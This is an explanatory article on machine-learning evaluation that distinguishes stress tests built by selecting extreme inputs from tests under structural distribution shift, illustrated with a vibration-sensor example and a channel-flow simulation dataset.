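# Intra-domain stress tests and structural distribution shift in machine-learning evaluation

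## What a test on unusual data can mean

Machine-learning evaluation measures how well a trained model performs on data not used in its training. The model takes an input, such as a photograph or a sensor reading, and returns a prediction, which the evaluator compares with a known correct answer. Most evaluations use ordinary cases. Because models in use must also handle rare cases and changed conditions, evaluators add tests on unusual data, commonly called "out-of-distribution" (OOD) tests.

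A test on unusual data can mean two different procedures, and a model can pass one and fail the other. In an intra-domain stress test, the evaluator keeps only the rarest or most extreme inputs from existing data. In a test under structural distribution shift, the evaluator collects new data with another sensor, at another site or under other conditions of use, so the process that produces the data has changed.

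### Training distribution, loss and the reference test set

Every dataset comes from a data-generating setup (or setup, for short), which consists of a population or a simulator that stands in for one, the instruments that record it, the processing of the recordings, the procedure that assigns the labels, and the conditions of use. A setup produces pairs of an input x and a label y, some more often than others, and the probabilities of all the pairs form a distribution, P(x, y). The training distribution is the one behind the data developers use to train the model. For photographs or patients, nobody can write this distribution down, and developers have only a finite sample from it.

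A loss is a number that scores one prediction against the correct label. In the simplest case it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one; for numerical predictions it is often the squared difference. The quantity of interest is the expected loss over the whole distribution, also called the risk:

R(f) = E[loss(f(x), y)], where the pairs (x, y) come from P(x, y).

With the 0-or-1 loss, R(f) is the probability that the model f makes an error. Nobody can compute R(f) directly, because P is unknown. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual workaround, which is to average the loss over a holdout set that comes from the same distribution as the training data but shares no examples with it. This holdout set is called the reference test set. It is easy to make, since a random split of one dataset is reasonable enough for this purpose, according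 to *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

The average loss on a reference test set has two limitations, and each has led to its own kind of test. First, the average weights every case by how often it occurs, so a failure that affects one case in a thousand can add at most 0.001 to the error rate, however serious the failure is. Rare inputs are also where one would expect trouble. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model may predict badly on inputs that the finite training sample hardly covered, even when the training and test distributions are identical. Stress tests address the first limitation. Second, the average describes only the setup that produced the data, so it does not show how the model would perform with next year's sensor.

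Defining "unusual" requires one more term, the support of a distribution, which is the region of inputs to which the distribution gives positive probability. The support is wider than the set of inputs in the training data, so an input can be new to a model and still lie well inside the support. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates this with modular addition, in which a network must add two whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 and return the remainder after division by p. Researchers train the network on a random subset of the p² possible pairs and test it on the rest. The test pairs are only missing entries in a finite table, and there is no distribution shift, because the training distribution gave every pair the same chance.

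### Inputs, labels and three kinds of shift

Any joint distribution of inputs and labels splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x).

P(x) describes how often each input occurs. P(y | x), read as "the probability of y given x", describes how probable each label is once the input is known. The joint distribution also equals P(y) × P(x | y). The three textbook kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

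Covariate shift is a change in P(x), the distribution of the input variables (covariates), while P(y | x) stays the same. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, engineers train a delivery drone's vision model on daytime images and then fly the drone at night. Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), so the same input now has a different correct answer. The chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in Dive into Deep Learning illustrates it with the names of soft drinks, which vary across the United States.

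The vocabulary is not settled. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) lists population drift as another name for covariate shift, and prior probability shift and target shift as other names for label shift. It also reports that critics find these two categories insufficient for common tasks. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) uses "semantic shift" for a change in P(y | x), including the appearance of new classes. Published classifications include considerably more than three kinds of shift.

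Support, the set of inputs that can occur under a distribution, matters for both covariate shift and concept shift. A standard correction for covariate shift multiplies the loss on each training example by the probability of that input under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. If the new data contain an input whose old probability was zero, the weight is infinite and the correction breaks down, according to *Dive into Deep Learning*. Detecting concept shift requires comparing the old and new values of P(y | x) at the same x, and there is no old value where x could not occur before. For this reason, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) calls the existing measure of change in P(y | x) ill-defined whenever the two supports differ.

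These definitions concern only probabilities, so a test can meet them without using a new source of data. Suppose an evaluator takes a reference test set and keeps only the inputs whose value exceeds a cut-off c, chosen so that 5% of the cases remain. These cases form a tail subset, and the quantity that ranks them is the selection variable. Above the cut-off, the new input distribution is P(x) / 0.05, so each of those inputs becomes twenty times as probable as before. Below it, the probability is zero. P(y | x) does not change. This is covariate shift by definition, although the evaluator has only filtered existing data. Amos Storkey's chapter in Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues' *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009) covers the reverse case, in which selection has shaped the training data, and likewise concludes that the result is simple covariate shift if the selection does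 not depend on the label.

Tamang and colleagues define test data as out-of-distribution whenever its joint distribution differs from that of the training data. The tail subset therefore qualifies, as does a test set of pet photographs with half of the cat pictures removed. The definition is broad enough to cover almost any test set other than a random sample.

### Three uses of "out-of-distribution"

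Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise this "difference-in-distribution" definition because it may lead people to believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. They replace it with four narrower types: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. For someone building or judging a test, the most useful division is by what the evaluator did to get the data, and at least three different practices share the name OOD.

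Some evaluators select extreme inputs. In *A multi-fidelity dataset of two-dimensional steady laminar channel flow around obstacles*, Saydam and Akgün (2026) simulated 4,500 flows through a channel, each past a single obstacle of random shape, size, rotation and position. They released the data with three "out-of-distribution" test sets. The first contains obstacles that block more than 38.9% of the channel's height, the second contains obstacles rotated by more than 41.8 degrees, and the third contains obstacles placed unusually far from the middle of the permitted range. Each cut-off is the 95th percentile of its measure, and the training data contain no case beyond any of the three. The random generator, flow solver and inlet speed are the same throughout. Saydam and Akgün call the sets a mild extrapolation, with no new shape families or flow conditions. Some papers call this situation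 "diversity shift", which *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) explains as test data from an unseen region of the input space with an unchanged data-generating process.

Other evaluators run perturbation tests, in which they alter inputs artificially. For example, they add motion blur or random noise to existing photographs and check whether the model still gives the right label. ImageNet-C, a corrupted version of the large photograph collection ImageNet, is a well-known example. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) used a similar approach in *Failing Loudly* to compare methods for detecting shift. They split each dataset at random, so that the parts began with the same distribution, and then applied a shift of known type and strength to the test part alone. These tests are attractive because the experimenter knows exactly what changed, but they include only the changes the experimenter thought to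 program.

The third practice is to collect data from a changed setup. In the survey by Yu and colleagues, the shift in the wildlife-photograph collection iWildCam comes from differences in location, and each source of images in the chest X-ray collection CXRMultisite is treated as a separate distribution. Another example is RVL-CDIP-N, a test set in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), which audits a widely used set of scanned pages in sixteen categories. RVL-CDIP-N has 1,002 documents from the same categories but a different source.

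Some researchers use "out-of-distribution" more narrowly, only for inputs from entirely new classes, while others include changes of style or context. The thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) records this disagreement. A test with new classes measures whether a system can recognise that none of its labels fits, which is a separate task from labelling a familiar thing correctly in unfamiliar conditions. Evaluators can mistake a known class for a new one. The RVL-CDIP audit found that later studies had used receipts and business cards as out-of-distribution inputs, although the dataset's "budget" category contains receipts and its "resume" category contains business cards. The dataset's creators had never published definitions of the categories, so later researchers had no way to know this.

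The term OOD is used just as loosely in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* that the label alone does not specify what changed. It could be the starting state, the way the system observes its surroundings, the behaviour of the environment or the reward. They want evaluators to name the change they tested whenever they claim that a system is robust.

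### The vibration alarm

An invented example shows how much the results can differ. A factory has 1,000 machines, each with a vibration sensor. A machine fails if its true vibration, v, is at least 7.0 mm/s. The original sensors are accurate, so each reading, x, equals v. An alarm flags every machine with a reading of 7.0 mm/s or more, so it makes no errors on these data.

The evaluator wants a harder test and selects the top 5% of readings. That gives fifty machines, all above 10 mm/s. The alarm flags every one, and all of them fail, so its error rate on the tail subset is zero.

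Then the factory replaces the sensors with a model that reads 20% low, so x = 0.8v. The alarm still triggers at a reading of 7.0, but a machine now reaches that reading only when its true vibration is 7.0 / 0.8 = 8.75 mm/s. Machines with a true vibration from 7.0 up to 8.75 mm/s will fail without a warning.

| True vibration (mm/s) | Machines | Fail? | Errors, original sensor | Reading on new sensor | Errors, new sensor |
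|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 7.0 | 800 | no | 0 | below 5.6 | 0 |
| 7.0 to just under 8.75 | 100 | yes | 0 | 5.6 to just under 7.0 | 100 |
| 8.75 to 10 | 50 | yes | 0 | 7.0 to 8.0 | 0 |
| above 10 | 50 | yes | 0 | above 8.0 | 0 |

Across the whole factory, the error rate rises from zero to 10%, and the alarm misses half of the 200 machines that fail. Suppose the evaluator then repeats the extreme test with the new sensor. Every reading has shrunk by the same proportion, so the ranking of the machines does not change, and the top 5% are the same fifty machines. Their readings are all above 8.0, so the alarm flags all fifty and the score is again perfect.

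This is because the errors lie in the middle of the range, close to the alarm's cut-off, while the fifty machines lie far above it. Their readings are extreme but easy for this alarm to classify. A machine just above 10 mm/s would read below 7.0 only if the sensor read more than 30% low, so the alarm would still pass the extreme test after any smaller loss of sensitivity.

Only the measurement function, which maps the state of the world to the recorded input, has changed; the machines and the rule by which they fail are the same. Storkey calls this domain shift. The label depends on some underlying quantity in the same way as before, but the instrument records that quantity through a different function. P(x) changes because all the readings are lower. P(y | x) changes too, because a reading of 6.0 used to mean a sound machine and now means a true vibration of 7.5 and a coming failure. Yet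 6.0 was an ordinary reading for the original sensor. Every input on which the alarm now errs lies inside the support of the old data, so a search for unusual readings would find nothing.

If the factory had owned no machines between 7.0 and 8.75 mm/s, the new sensor would have done no harm, which fits the remark by Rabanser and colleagues that distributions shift constantly in practice and that the changes are often benign. Some faults, however, do affect extreme readings. Storkey mentions that sensors may be more likely to fail in the conditions that cause extreme measurements. A sensor that cut out above 10 mm/s and returned zero would hide exactly the fifty worst machines. To detect that fault by testing on the top 5%, the evaluator would have to select machines by their true vibration, because a reading of zero would never be in the top 5%.

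In the factory as first described, though, the alarm scored perfectly on the most violent machines both before and after it began to miss half of all failures. Passing the extreme test therefore did not show how well the alarm detected failures on the other machines.

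## How to tell whether a test changes the inputs or the setup

In the factory example, it was obvious which test used a new sensor. For a published test set, the evaluator has to write down how the cases were produced and compare each step with how the training data were produced.

### World state, measurement and label

The world state, z, is the thing being measured, such as a patient's anatomy or a machine's true vibration. The measurement function, m, turns the state into the recorded input, x = m(z). The labelling relation, P(y | z), gives the probability of each label y for a given state. The setup consists of m, P(y | z), the distribution P(z) of states in the population, and the conditions of use.

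*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) applies this model to scans, which it treats as imperfect measurements of unobserved anatomy. It calls a change in P(z) "population shift" and a change in the step from anatomy to image "acquisition shift". In one of its examples, researchers train a model on 3-tesla research scans of mostly older patients' brains, and a clinic then uses it on 1.5-tesla scans of patients of other ages, so both shifts occur at once.

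The separation of z from x matters because a model sees only x. If the label depends on the input only through the state, then

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | z) × P(z | x), summed over all states z.

P(z | x) describes which states could have produced a given input, and it depends on the instrument. A new instrument can therefore change P(y | x) even if the labelling relation stays the same, as the new vibration sensor did. Some of the medical literature overlooks this. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists differences in scanners, protocols and patient populations together as causes of covariate shift, under which P(y | x) is constant by definition. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) defines acquisition shift as a change in the mapping x = f(z), but it also names different scanners as a common cause of covariate shift. Switching scanners counts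 as covariate shift only if P(y | x) stays the same, which somebody has to check.

Keeping only the highest inputs changes how often each z appears in the test but does not change m or P(y | z). If the instrument is noisy, so that x = m(z, e), where e is the random error of a single measurement, the top readings include many cases in which e happened to be large. Selection then changes how often each pair of z and e appears, so the average error in the tail subset is higher than usual even though the instrument has not changed. Castro and colleagues similarly argue that excluding noisy or low-contrast scans during quality control has an effect akin to acquisition shift.

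The model also has to be applied carefully when labels come from the recording itself. Radiologists outline a tumour on the image, so a blurrier scanner can change the labels as well as the inputs. With biopsy results, the causal direction is reversed, because the disease causes the appearance. If the disease becomes more common, an ambiguous-looking lesion is more likely to be malignant, so P(y | z) changes even if the labelling rule stays the same.

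### Four questions about a test set

The evaluator can ask one question about each part of the setup. The answers come from records of how people collected the data. Castro and colleagues also begin their checklist by reconstructing "the full story of the dataset".

| Question | What to look up | What a "no" means |
|---|---|---|
| Could the old setup have produced this case? | Population, dates, places, limits of a simulator | The population is new |
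| Is the instrument the same? | Device, settings, software, processing | m has changed |
| Is the labelling rule the same? | Instructions, annotators, definitions of the classes | P(y given z) has changed |
| Do the model's outputs have the same consequences? | Who acts on them, and what an error costs | The conditions of use have changed |

If all four answers are yes and the evaluator picked the cases for being rare or extreme, the test is an intra-domain stress test. If any answer is no, it is a test under structural distribution shift, and that question shows which part changed. In a perturbation test, such as one that blurs photographs, the answer about the instrument is no, because blurring amounts to adding a step to m. The change is simulated, so the result depends on how closely the added step resembles a real camera fault.

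To tell whether a test changes the inputs or the setup, it helps to ask whether the evaluator could have assembled the test set by selecting cases from unlimited data produced by the old setup. In Saydam and Akgün's channel-flow simulations, the generator discards any obstacle that blocks more than 40% of the channel's height and draws another. This setup could therefore produce a test obstacle that blocks 39%, however rarely, but not one that blocks 45%, even if the solver and mesh stay the same.

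Labelling rules can differ without anyone announcing it. Castro and colleagues give the example of an international project in which health centres use slightly different grading scales, or some employ trainees and others senior radiologists. They see no clear solution without assumptions about how the change arose, and they expect that people may have to recalibrate the labels or re-annotate some of the data.

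A change in consequences is the easiest to overlook, because the data files may be identical. Suppose the vibration alarm used to print a warning and now stops the machine. A false alarm is now a more serious error, so the loss function is different and the risk R(f) changes even on the same inputs and labels. The new use also affects later data. A machine that the alarm stops in time does not fail, so the records will show fewer failures at high vibration.

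### Why the selection variable matters

Selecting cases from existing data does not always leave P(y | x) unchanged. Let S = 1 mean that a case enters the test. By Bayes' rule,

P(y | x, S = 1) = P(y | x) × P(S = 1 | x, y) / P(S = 1 | x).

If selection depends only on x, the label does not affect the chance of entering the test for a given x. The two selection probabilities are then equal and cancel, leaving P(y | x).

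If 1,000 patients have scans that look the same to the model and 100 of them have a disease, the correct probability of disease for that scan is 10%. An evaluator who selects on the scan keeps all of these patients, none of them, or a random share, so the probability for any patients kept is still 10%. Outcome selection, which means choosing cases by the result the model should predict, changes the probability. If the evaluator keeps all 100 ill patients and 100 of the 900 healthy ones, the probability for the same scan becomes 50%.

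Selection on metadata hidden from the model can have the same effect. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 patients are over 80 and 60 of those are ill, while 40 of the other 800 are ill. Restricting the test to patients over 80 raises the probability of illness given this scan from 10% to 30%. A model that predicts 10% is right for the whole population but wrong for this test, although the scanner and the diagnostic rule are the same. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) states the general fact that an intervention on the inputs does not change the distribution of the label given both the inputs and the hidden variables, but may change its distribution given the inputs alone.

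Whether a variable counts as hidden depends on what the evaluator gives the model. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a survey of natural language processing, mentions the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review. If a model trained on software reviews sees only the text, testing it on cosmetics reviews changes the correct label for that phrase. If the input also names the product category, the same test changes only the input distribution, P(x).

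A selection rule that uses both the input and the outcome can create patterns that don't exist in the population. If an evaluator keeps every case that either looks extreme or turned out to be ill, all the ordinary-looking patients in the test are ill. Sometimes the selection happens before the evaluator sees the data. Doctors refer patients for biopsy only if a skin lesion already looks suspicious, so, as Castro and colleagues point out, a dataset with biopsy labels is unrepresentative of pigmented lesions in general.

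The stress test is easiest to interpret when the selection variable is part of x. A model that had learned P(y | x) perfectly would still give the right probabilities on the tail subset, so any wrong probabilities there come from a fault in the model. If the subset is selected by outcome, even a perfect model can look wrong. The four questions get the same answers in both cases, so the evaluator has to record the selection variable separately.

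### Where published classifications put the line

Published classifications use other criteria, and the same test can change category from one paper to the next. In a widely used collection of ten datasets, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, treat data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals, cameras or regions:

P(x, y) = Σ q(d) × P(x, y | d), summed over the domains d,

where q(d) is the share of domain d. Under subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in training, but the shares differ. Under domain generalization, no test domain occurs in training. The line therefore depends on what the developers put into the training set, and it determines the usual score: the error on the worst domain for subpopulation shift and the average error for domain generalization.

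*BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) uses "subpopulation shift" for the opposite case, in which the test groups are absent from training. A model might learn the class "dog" from poodles and terriers and then have to recognise Dalmatians. Koh and colleagues would call this domain generalization. By the four questions it is an intra-domain stress test, because all the pictures come from ImageNet. Santurkar and colleagues split one existing dataset so that differences in data collection would not affect the result. A test can be hard even when the setup is unchanged. In most cases here, the models' accuracy fell by more than 30%, while human annotators' accuracy fell only slightly.

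Zhai's thesis *Contextures* (2025) classifies distribution shifts by support, the set of inputs a distribution can produce. If the test distribution's support lies inside that of the training distribution, the change is a subpopulation shift; if the test may contain inputs from outside it, the problem is domain generalization. Zhai argues that research on foundation models, which are large models trained on very broad data and then adapted to many tasks, only needs to study subpopulation shift. Their training sets are so large that a wholly new kind of test input is very unlikely, and people usually train the model further before using it on a new distribution. But Zhai also assumes that the correct answer for each input never changes, so the argument covers new inputs but not new instruments or labelling rules, either of which can change the correct answer for an input the model has seen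 many times.

Hupkes and colleagues classify tests by how much control the experimenter has. They imagine one base distribution over inputs, labels and some property τ, such as sentence length or date of writing, and a rule that assigns each case to training or testing according to τ. In "partitioned natural" data the experimenter chooses the rule, for example by moving the longer sentences of a translation corpus into the test set. In a "naturally occurring" shift the experimenter uses two existing collections as they are, from different annotators, periods or populations. Two further categories cover data written or generated for the purpose. Partitioned data usually correspond to an intra-domain stress test and natural shifts usually to a structural one, but whether the experimenter controls the split is a separate question from whether the setup stays the same. For example, an experimenter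 who divides one corpus by annotator has chosen the rule but has also changed the labelling.

*Unifying Unsupervised Graph-Level Anomaly Detection and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares methods for detecting unusual graphs, many of which represent molecules. It uses "inter-dataset shift" for unusual graphs that come from another dataset and "intra-dataset shift" for those that come from the same one. The intra-dataset group includes splits by molecule size, which are ordinary selection, and splits by assay, in which the protein target differs. A molecule that acts on one protein may do nothing to another, so P(y | z) would change within a single dataset for a model that predicts activity.

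Specialists in satellite imagery often grade shifts by size. In *Distribution Shifts at Scale*, Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues call a shift near if it can arise within one satellite source, through seasons, clouds or a degrading sensor, and far if the satellite or sensor type differs. A degrading sensor changes m, so a near shift can be structural. Their measurements also suggest that a shift's size is a poor guide to whether it changes the inputs or the setup. They trained classifiers to tell familiar images from shifted ones and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the true origin of each image was available in training, the classifier scored 1.00 at separating floods in Nepal from floods in the American Midwest, although the task of outlining buildings was the same for both. It scored only 0.63 at separating images of highways from nine other types of land, although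 the original model had never learned the highway class.

The table applies three of these criteria to four tests of the vibration alarm. Each sensor counts as a domain, and so does the tail of extreme readings.

| Test | Domain in training? (Koh and colleagues) | Inside the training support? (Zhai) | Same setup? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% of readings, similar cases left in training | yes | yes | yes |
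| Top 5% of readings, all such cases removed from training | no | no | yes |
| New sensor, readings within the old range | no | yes | no |
| New sensor, readings beyond the old range | no | no | no |

The criteria give different results in the two middle rows. Removing the tail from the training data shrinks the training support but doesn't change the setup. The new sensor does change the setup, although the inputs are still within the training support.

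The word "structural" is also confusing because papers use it in different senses. For Hupkes and colleagues, structural generalisation is the ability to handle grammatical forms, such as an unfamiliar sentence construction or the plural of an invented word. Christiansen and colleagues use a "structural causal model", which is a set of equations that give each variable in terms of its causes. Neither sense refers to new sensors. "Label shift" is also confusing, since Hupkes and colleagues use it for a change in P(y | x), which most other authors call concept shift.

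### Hard cases

Extreme heat can saturate a sensor. A thermometer with a ceiling of 50 °C records 50 for every higher temperature. Suppose a battery fails above 55 °C, and that in the old data 10 of every 100 readings of 50 came from batteries that hot. P(failure | x = 50) is then 10%. An evaluator who selects the old readings of 50 is running an intra-domain stress test, and the probability is still 10%. In a hotter summer, half of the readings of 50 might come from batteries above 55 °C, and the probability would rise to 50% with the same thermometer and the same batteries. Only P(z) has changed, but P(y | x) changes with it because many states share one reading. If the heat also damages the thermometer, so that it reads wrongly on the next cool day, m has changed too.

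Labelling procedures can also fail on extreme inputs. Saydam and Akgün replaced 18 obstacles because the flow solver had not converged after 10,000 iterations. All 18 blocked between 36% and 40% of the channel, close to the cut-off for the high-blockage test set. Some of these flows may still have a steady solution that the standard procedure missed. The test set therefore contains only the extreme cases that the solver could label.

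Switching to a new sensor whose readings stay within the old range is a structural shift, as in the vibration example. The evaluator may learn of the switch only from the equipment record.

Testing on a single hospital can change either the inputs or the setup, depending on which setup produced the training data. The tumour collection in WILDS has tissue images from five hospitals, and the test uses a hospital that is absent from training. If the training set had included images from that hospital, it would have been a subgroup, even though its slides and patients were the same. If developers pooled hospitals A, B and C, their setup is the mixture, and a test on C alone selects by hospital name. The model does not see that name, so P(y | x) in C may differ from its value in the pooled data. Hospital D is outside the mixture, and a test there is structural if its scanner, staining or patients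 differ in any way that the pool did not include.

Choosing the hottest days from weather records of 1960 to 1990 is an intra-domain stress test. Testing on days from the 2020s is different, even with the same thermometer in the same field, because the climate that generates the days has warmed. Many of those days could have occurred under the old climate and are now just more frequent, so an evaluator could imitate them by giving more weight to old hot days. Others may have been practically impossible before, and reweighting cannot reproduce those. Reweighting can also fail for days with a familiar temperature if something outside x has changed, such as the dryness of the soil. Koh and colleagues split a comparable problem in two for satellite images of land use, treating later years as new domains and regions as subgroups.

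Testing a language model on the longest prompts from existing logs is a stress test with length as the selection variable. If the software cuts off prompts above some limit, different requests can become the same input, as with the thermometer's ceiling. Adding tools, meaning functions such as web search that the surrounding software lets the model call, changes the setup. Once the model can search the web, the right response to a question about today's weather changes from admitting ignorance to searching, so the labelling relation is different. Consequences also change if a tool can send an email or delete a file. When the prompt describes the tools, the correct response to each full input may stay fixed, just as naming the product category resolves the ambiguity of "it doesn't run". Even then, the setup has changed, because the old software could not carry out the calls.

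The question about the old setup is also hard to answer for language models, because outsiders often cannot see the training data. Hupkes and colleagues use the term "assumed shift" for studies that assume a difference between training and test data without checking it. An evaluator who cannot see the training data can still establish whether the tools, the labelling rule and the consequences are the same, but should leave open whether the training data included similar prompts.

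### Differences of degree

Several of these questions have a clear yes-or-no answer formally but not in practice. A hospital with a share of q(d) = 0.00001 in a training set of 100,000 images contributes one image on average. It is formally a subgroup, but the model has almost no chance to learn from it. Koh and colleagues acknowledge such cases and call a problem hybrid if it mixes their two types.

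Distance from the training data is gradual too. Christiansen and colleagues call a set of changes support-extending if it produces inputs outside the training support. If the true relation between input and output can be any continuous function, no model has a guarantee out there, because two relations can agree on all the training inputs and differ by any amount elsewhere. A limit on how steeply the relation can rise or fall restores a partial guarantee. Let K be the steepest slope allowed and δ the greatest distance from a new input to the old support. For a model that is exactly right inside the support, and for changes that set the inputs independently of hidden variables, the worst-case squared error exceeds the best achievable value by at most

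4 × δ² × K².

With K = 2, the bound is 16 at a distance of 1 and 64 at a distance of 2. The bound assumes that the relation between state and label stays the same, so it does not apply to a new labelling rule at any distance.

Instruments also drift. A sensor that reads 0.1% low after a year of use strictly has a different m, but few evaluators would call its readings a structural shift. Whether a change counts as structural depends on how large it is compared with the variation already in the training data. If the factory had trained its alarm on fifty sensors whose sensitivity varied by 5%, another sensor that read 3% low would be one more draw from the same setup.

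Whether a test changes the inputs or the setup depends on how broadly the evaluator describes the setup. If the setup is "scans from hospital scanners", almost any hospital is a subgroup. If it is "scans from hospital A with version 3 of the software", a routine update is a structural shift. Both descriptions can be reasonable, but the evaluator should choose one before seeing the scores. Otherwise, the evaluator can too easily change the description after a good result and claim success on a structural shift after testing only a subgroup.

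## Selecting extreme inputs from existing data

To build an intra-domain stress test, developers decide which variable to rank the cases by, where to put the cut-off, whether to test one end of the range or both, and whether to keep similar cases in the training data. The channel-flow dataset of Saydam and Akgün is a convenient example because a random generator with published limits produced all 4,500 flows. Developers can use the dataset to train models that predict an accurate flow, or a quantity such as the drag on the obstacle, from a coarse simulation that takes little compute.

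### The selection variable

The three selection variables, blockage, rotation and position, all describe the geometry, which the model receives as input. Blockage is a fraction of the channel's 120 mm height, and rotation ignores the direction of the angle. Position combines two shifts into one distance:

d = √[(a / 20)² + (b / 15)²]

Here a and b are the obstacle's distances in millimetres from the middle of its permitted range, along and across the channel. The constants 20 and 15 are half the widths of the two ranges.

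Under this formula, an obstacle shifted as far as possible towards one wall, but central along the channel, has d = 1. This is below the cut-off of 1.196, so the obstacle can stay in the training data. To enter the test set, it would also have to lie at least 13 mm off centre along the channel. The test therefore covers unusual combinations of two shifts, each of which appears separately in the training data. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) call this a composition split in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*. In one of their examples, a model is trained on small hearts and large squares, then tested on large hearts and small squares.

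Cases that are extreme on the selection variable usually differ in other ways too. The channel-flow dataset is split equally among small, normal and large obstacles, and equally among five shape families, two of which are triangles. A random draw of 224 flows would contain about 75 large obstacles, 90 triangles and 45 diamonds. The high-blockage set, which also has 224 flows, contains 169 large obstacles, 159 triangles and one diamond. A model that did badly on this set might have trouble with high blockage or with large triangles. To find out which, an evaluator could score it on large triangles just below the cut-off. The rotation set has disproportionately few large obstacles, with 187 of its 216 being small or normal. Saydam and Akgün suggest that rotating a large obstacle often makes it too tall for the generator's blockage limit or moves it into the high-blockage set.

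Most datasets have no generator with named parameters, so the evaluator must find a variable in the data. Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) use a general recipe for tables of data in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*. They fit a simple statistical model, pick the two numerical features with the most influence on its predictions, and mark every case in the lowest or highest 2.5% of either feature. Each feature leaves 95% of the cases unmarked. If the two features are independent, the marked share is

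1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, or 9.75%.

If the two features are correlated, the share of cases that are extreme on at least one can range from 5%, when the same cases are extreme on both, to 10%, when no case is extreme on both. With ten independent features, the share would be 40%, which is too large for "extreme" to mean much.

Blørstad and colleagues remove the marked cases from training and then add ordinary cases until the test set holds about 20% of the data, so just under half of the test set is extreme. A model with an error rate of 30% on the extreme cases and 10% on the others would have an overall error rate of about 20%, so the evaluator should report the two groups separately. This method doesn't guarantee a hard test. On Californian housing data, the typical error of a single neural network rose from about 0.1 to 0.54, but on a diabetes dataset the errors stayed similar. This can happen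 when an influential feature has a simple effect that continues unchanged beyond the cut-off.

Selecting extreme images requires a variable that a program can compute from the pixels. In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024) studied models that predict how neurons in a monkey's visual cortex respond to photographs. They ranked the photographs by contrast, hue, saturation, intensity and colour temperature. When they held out the top quarter on one attribute, the models kept between 20% and 66% of their usual predictive performance. These are large losses for such simple properties, which few people would think make a photograph unusual.

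Selecting on a single variable misses cases whose values are unusual only in combination. A height of 190 cm is ordinary and so is a weight of 50 kg, but few people have both. Ranking by distance from the training data can catch such cases. Madan and colleagues tried a version of this, measuring distance with the internal features of an image-recognition network. They chose one photograph at random and sorted the rest by distance from it. They used the nearest 80% for training and an ordinary test set, those between the 90th and 95th percentiles for a "near" test, and those above the 95th for a "far" test. They discarded the photographs between the 80th and 90th percentiles to leave a gap. Performance was lower on the near test than on the ordinary one, and lower still on the far test.

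Distance has drawbacks as a selection variable. It depends on the network that supplies the features, so switching networks may change which photographs are selected. A low score is also hard to explain, because an engineer can't work out what to fix just from knowing that the inputs are far away. And a photograph that is far from one photograph may still be close to a training case, so the evaluator has to check the distance to the nearest training case separately.

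Some evaluators select cases by their target value, such as the patients with the highest measured blood sugar. This is outcome selection, which can make even a perfect model look wrong unless the input fully determines the label. The flow solver, for example, always returns the same drag for the same geometry, so choosing the flows with the highest drag amounts to choosing certain geometries.

### The cut-off

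The cut-offs at the 95th percentile leave about 225 flows in each tail. Thirty flows lie in two of the three tails, and none lies in all three. A flow in two tails goes only to whichever set comes first in the order blockage, rotation, position, so the later sets are smaller.

| Test set | Cut-off | Limit of the generator | Flows beyond the cut-off | Flows in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockage | 0.389 | 0.40 | 224 | 224 |
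| Rotation | 41.8° | 45° | 225 | 216 |
| Position | 1.196 | 1.414 | 225 | 204 |

The overlap rule ensures that no flow is counted twice, but it also removes some of the hardest candidates from the rotation and position sets. An evaluator who wants the score for every strongly rotated obstacle has to add back the nine assigned to the blockage set. Saydam and Akgün randomly divided the remaining 3,856 flows, within each size and family, into 3,085 for training, 385 for validation and 386 for the reference test set.

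A percentile describes how rare a case is, but not how far it lies from the others. Blockage in the dataset runs from 0.08 to 0.40. The cut-off of 0.389 corresponds to an obstacle height of 46.7 mm, and the generator's limit corresponds to 48 mm, so no obstacle in the high-blockage set is more than about 1.3 mm taller than the tallest one a model may have trained on. The rotation set goes at most 3.2 degrees beyond the training data. The extrapolation is therefore mild, as Saydam and Akgün say, and a good score on these sets would be little evidence that a model can handle an obstacle that fills half the channel.

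The generator cannot supply such obstacles because its solver cannot label them reliably. In pilot runs, a growing share of the simulations failed to converge once blockage passed about 0.45, meaning the solver stopped getting closer to a steady solution. At 0.40 almost all of them converged, so Saydam and Akgün set the limit there. They suspect, but did not test, that the flow behind a very large obstacle may become unsteady. If so, a single steady flow would no longer be the correct label, and a harder test would need a different kind of simulation.

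Lowering the cut-off tests longer extrapolation with the same data. With a cut-off at the median blockage of 0.28, the tallest test obstacle would be about 14 mm taller than any in training. But the model would train on only half of the flows, and a worse score might be due to the smaller training set. Raising the cut-off to the 99th percentile would leave only 45 flows for testing, too few for a precise score.

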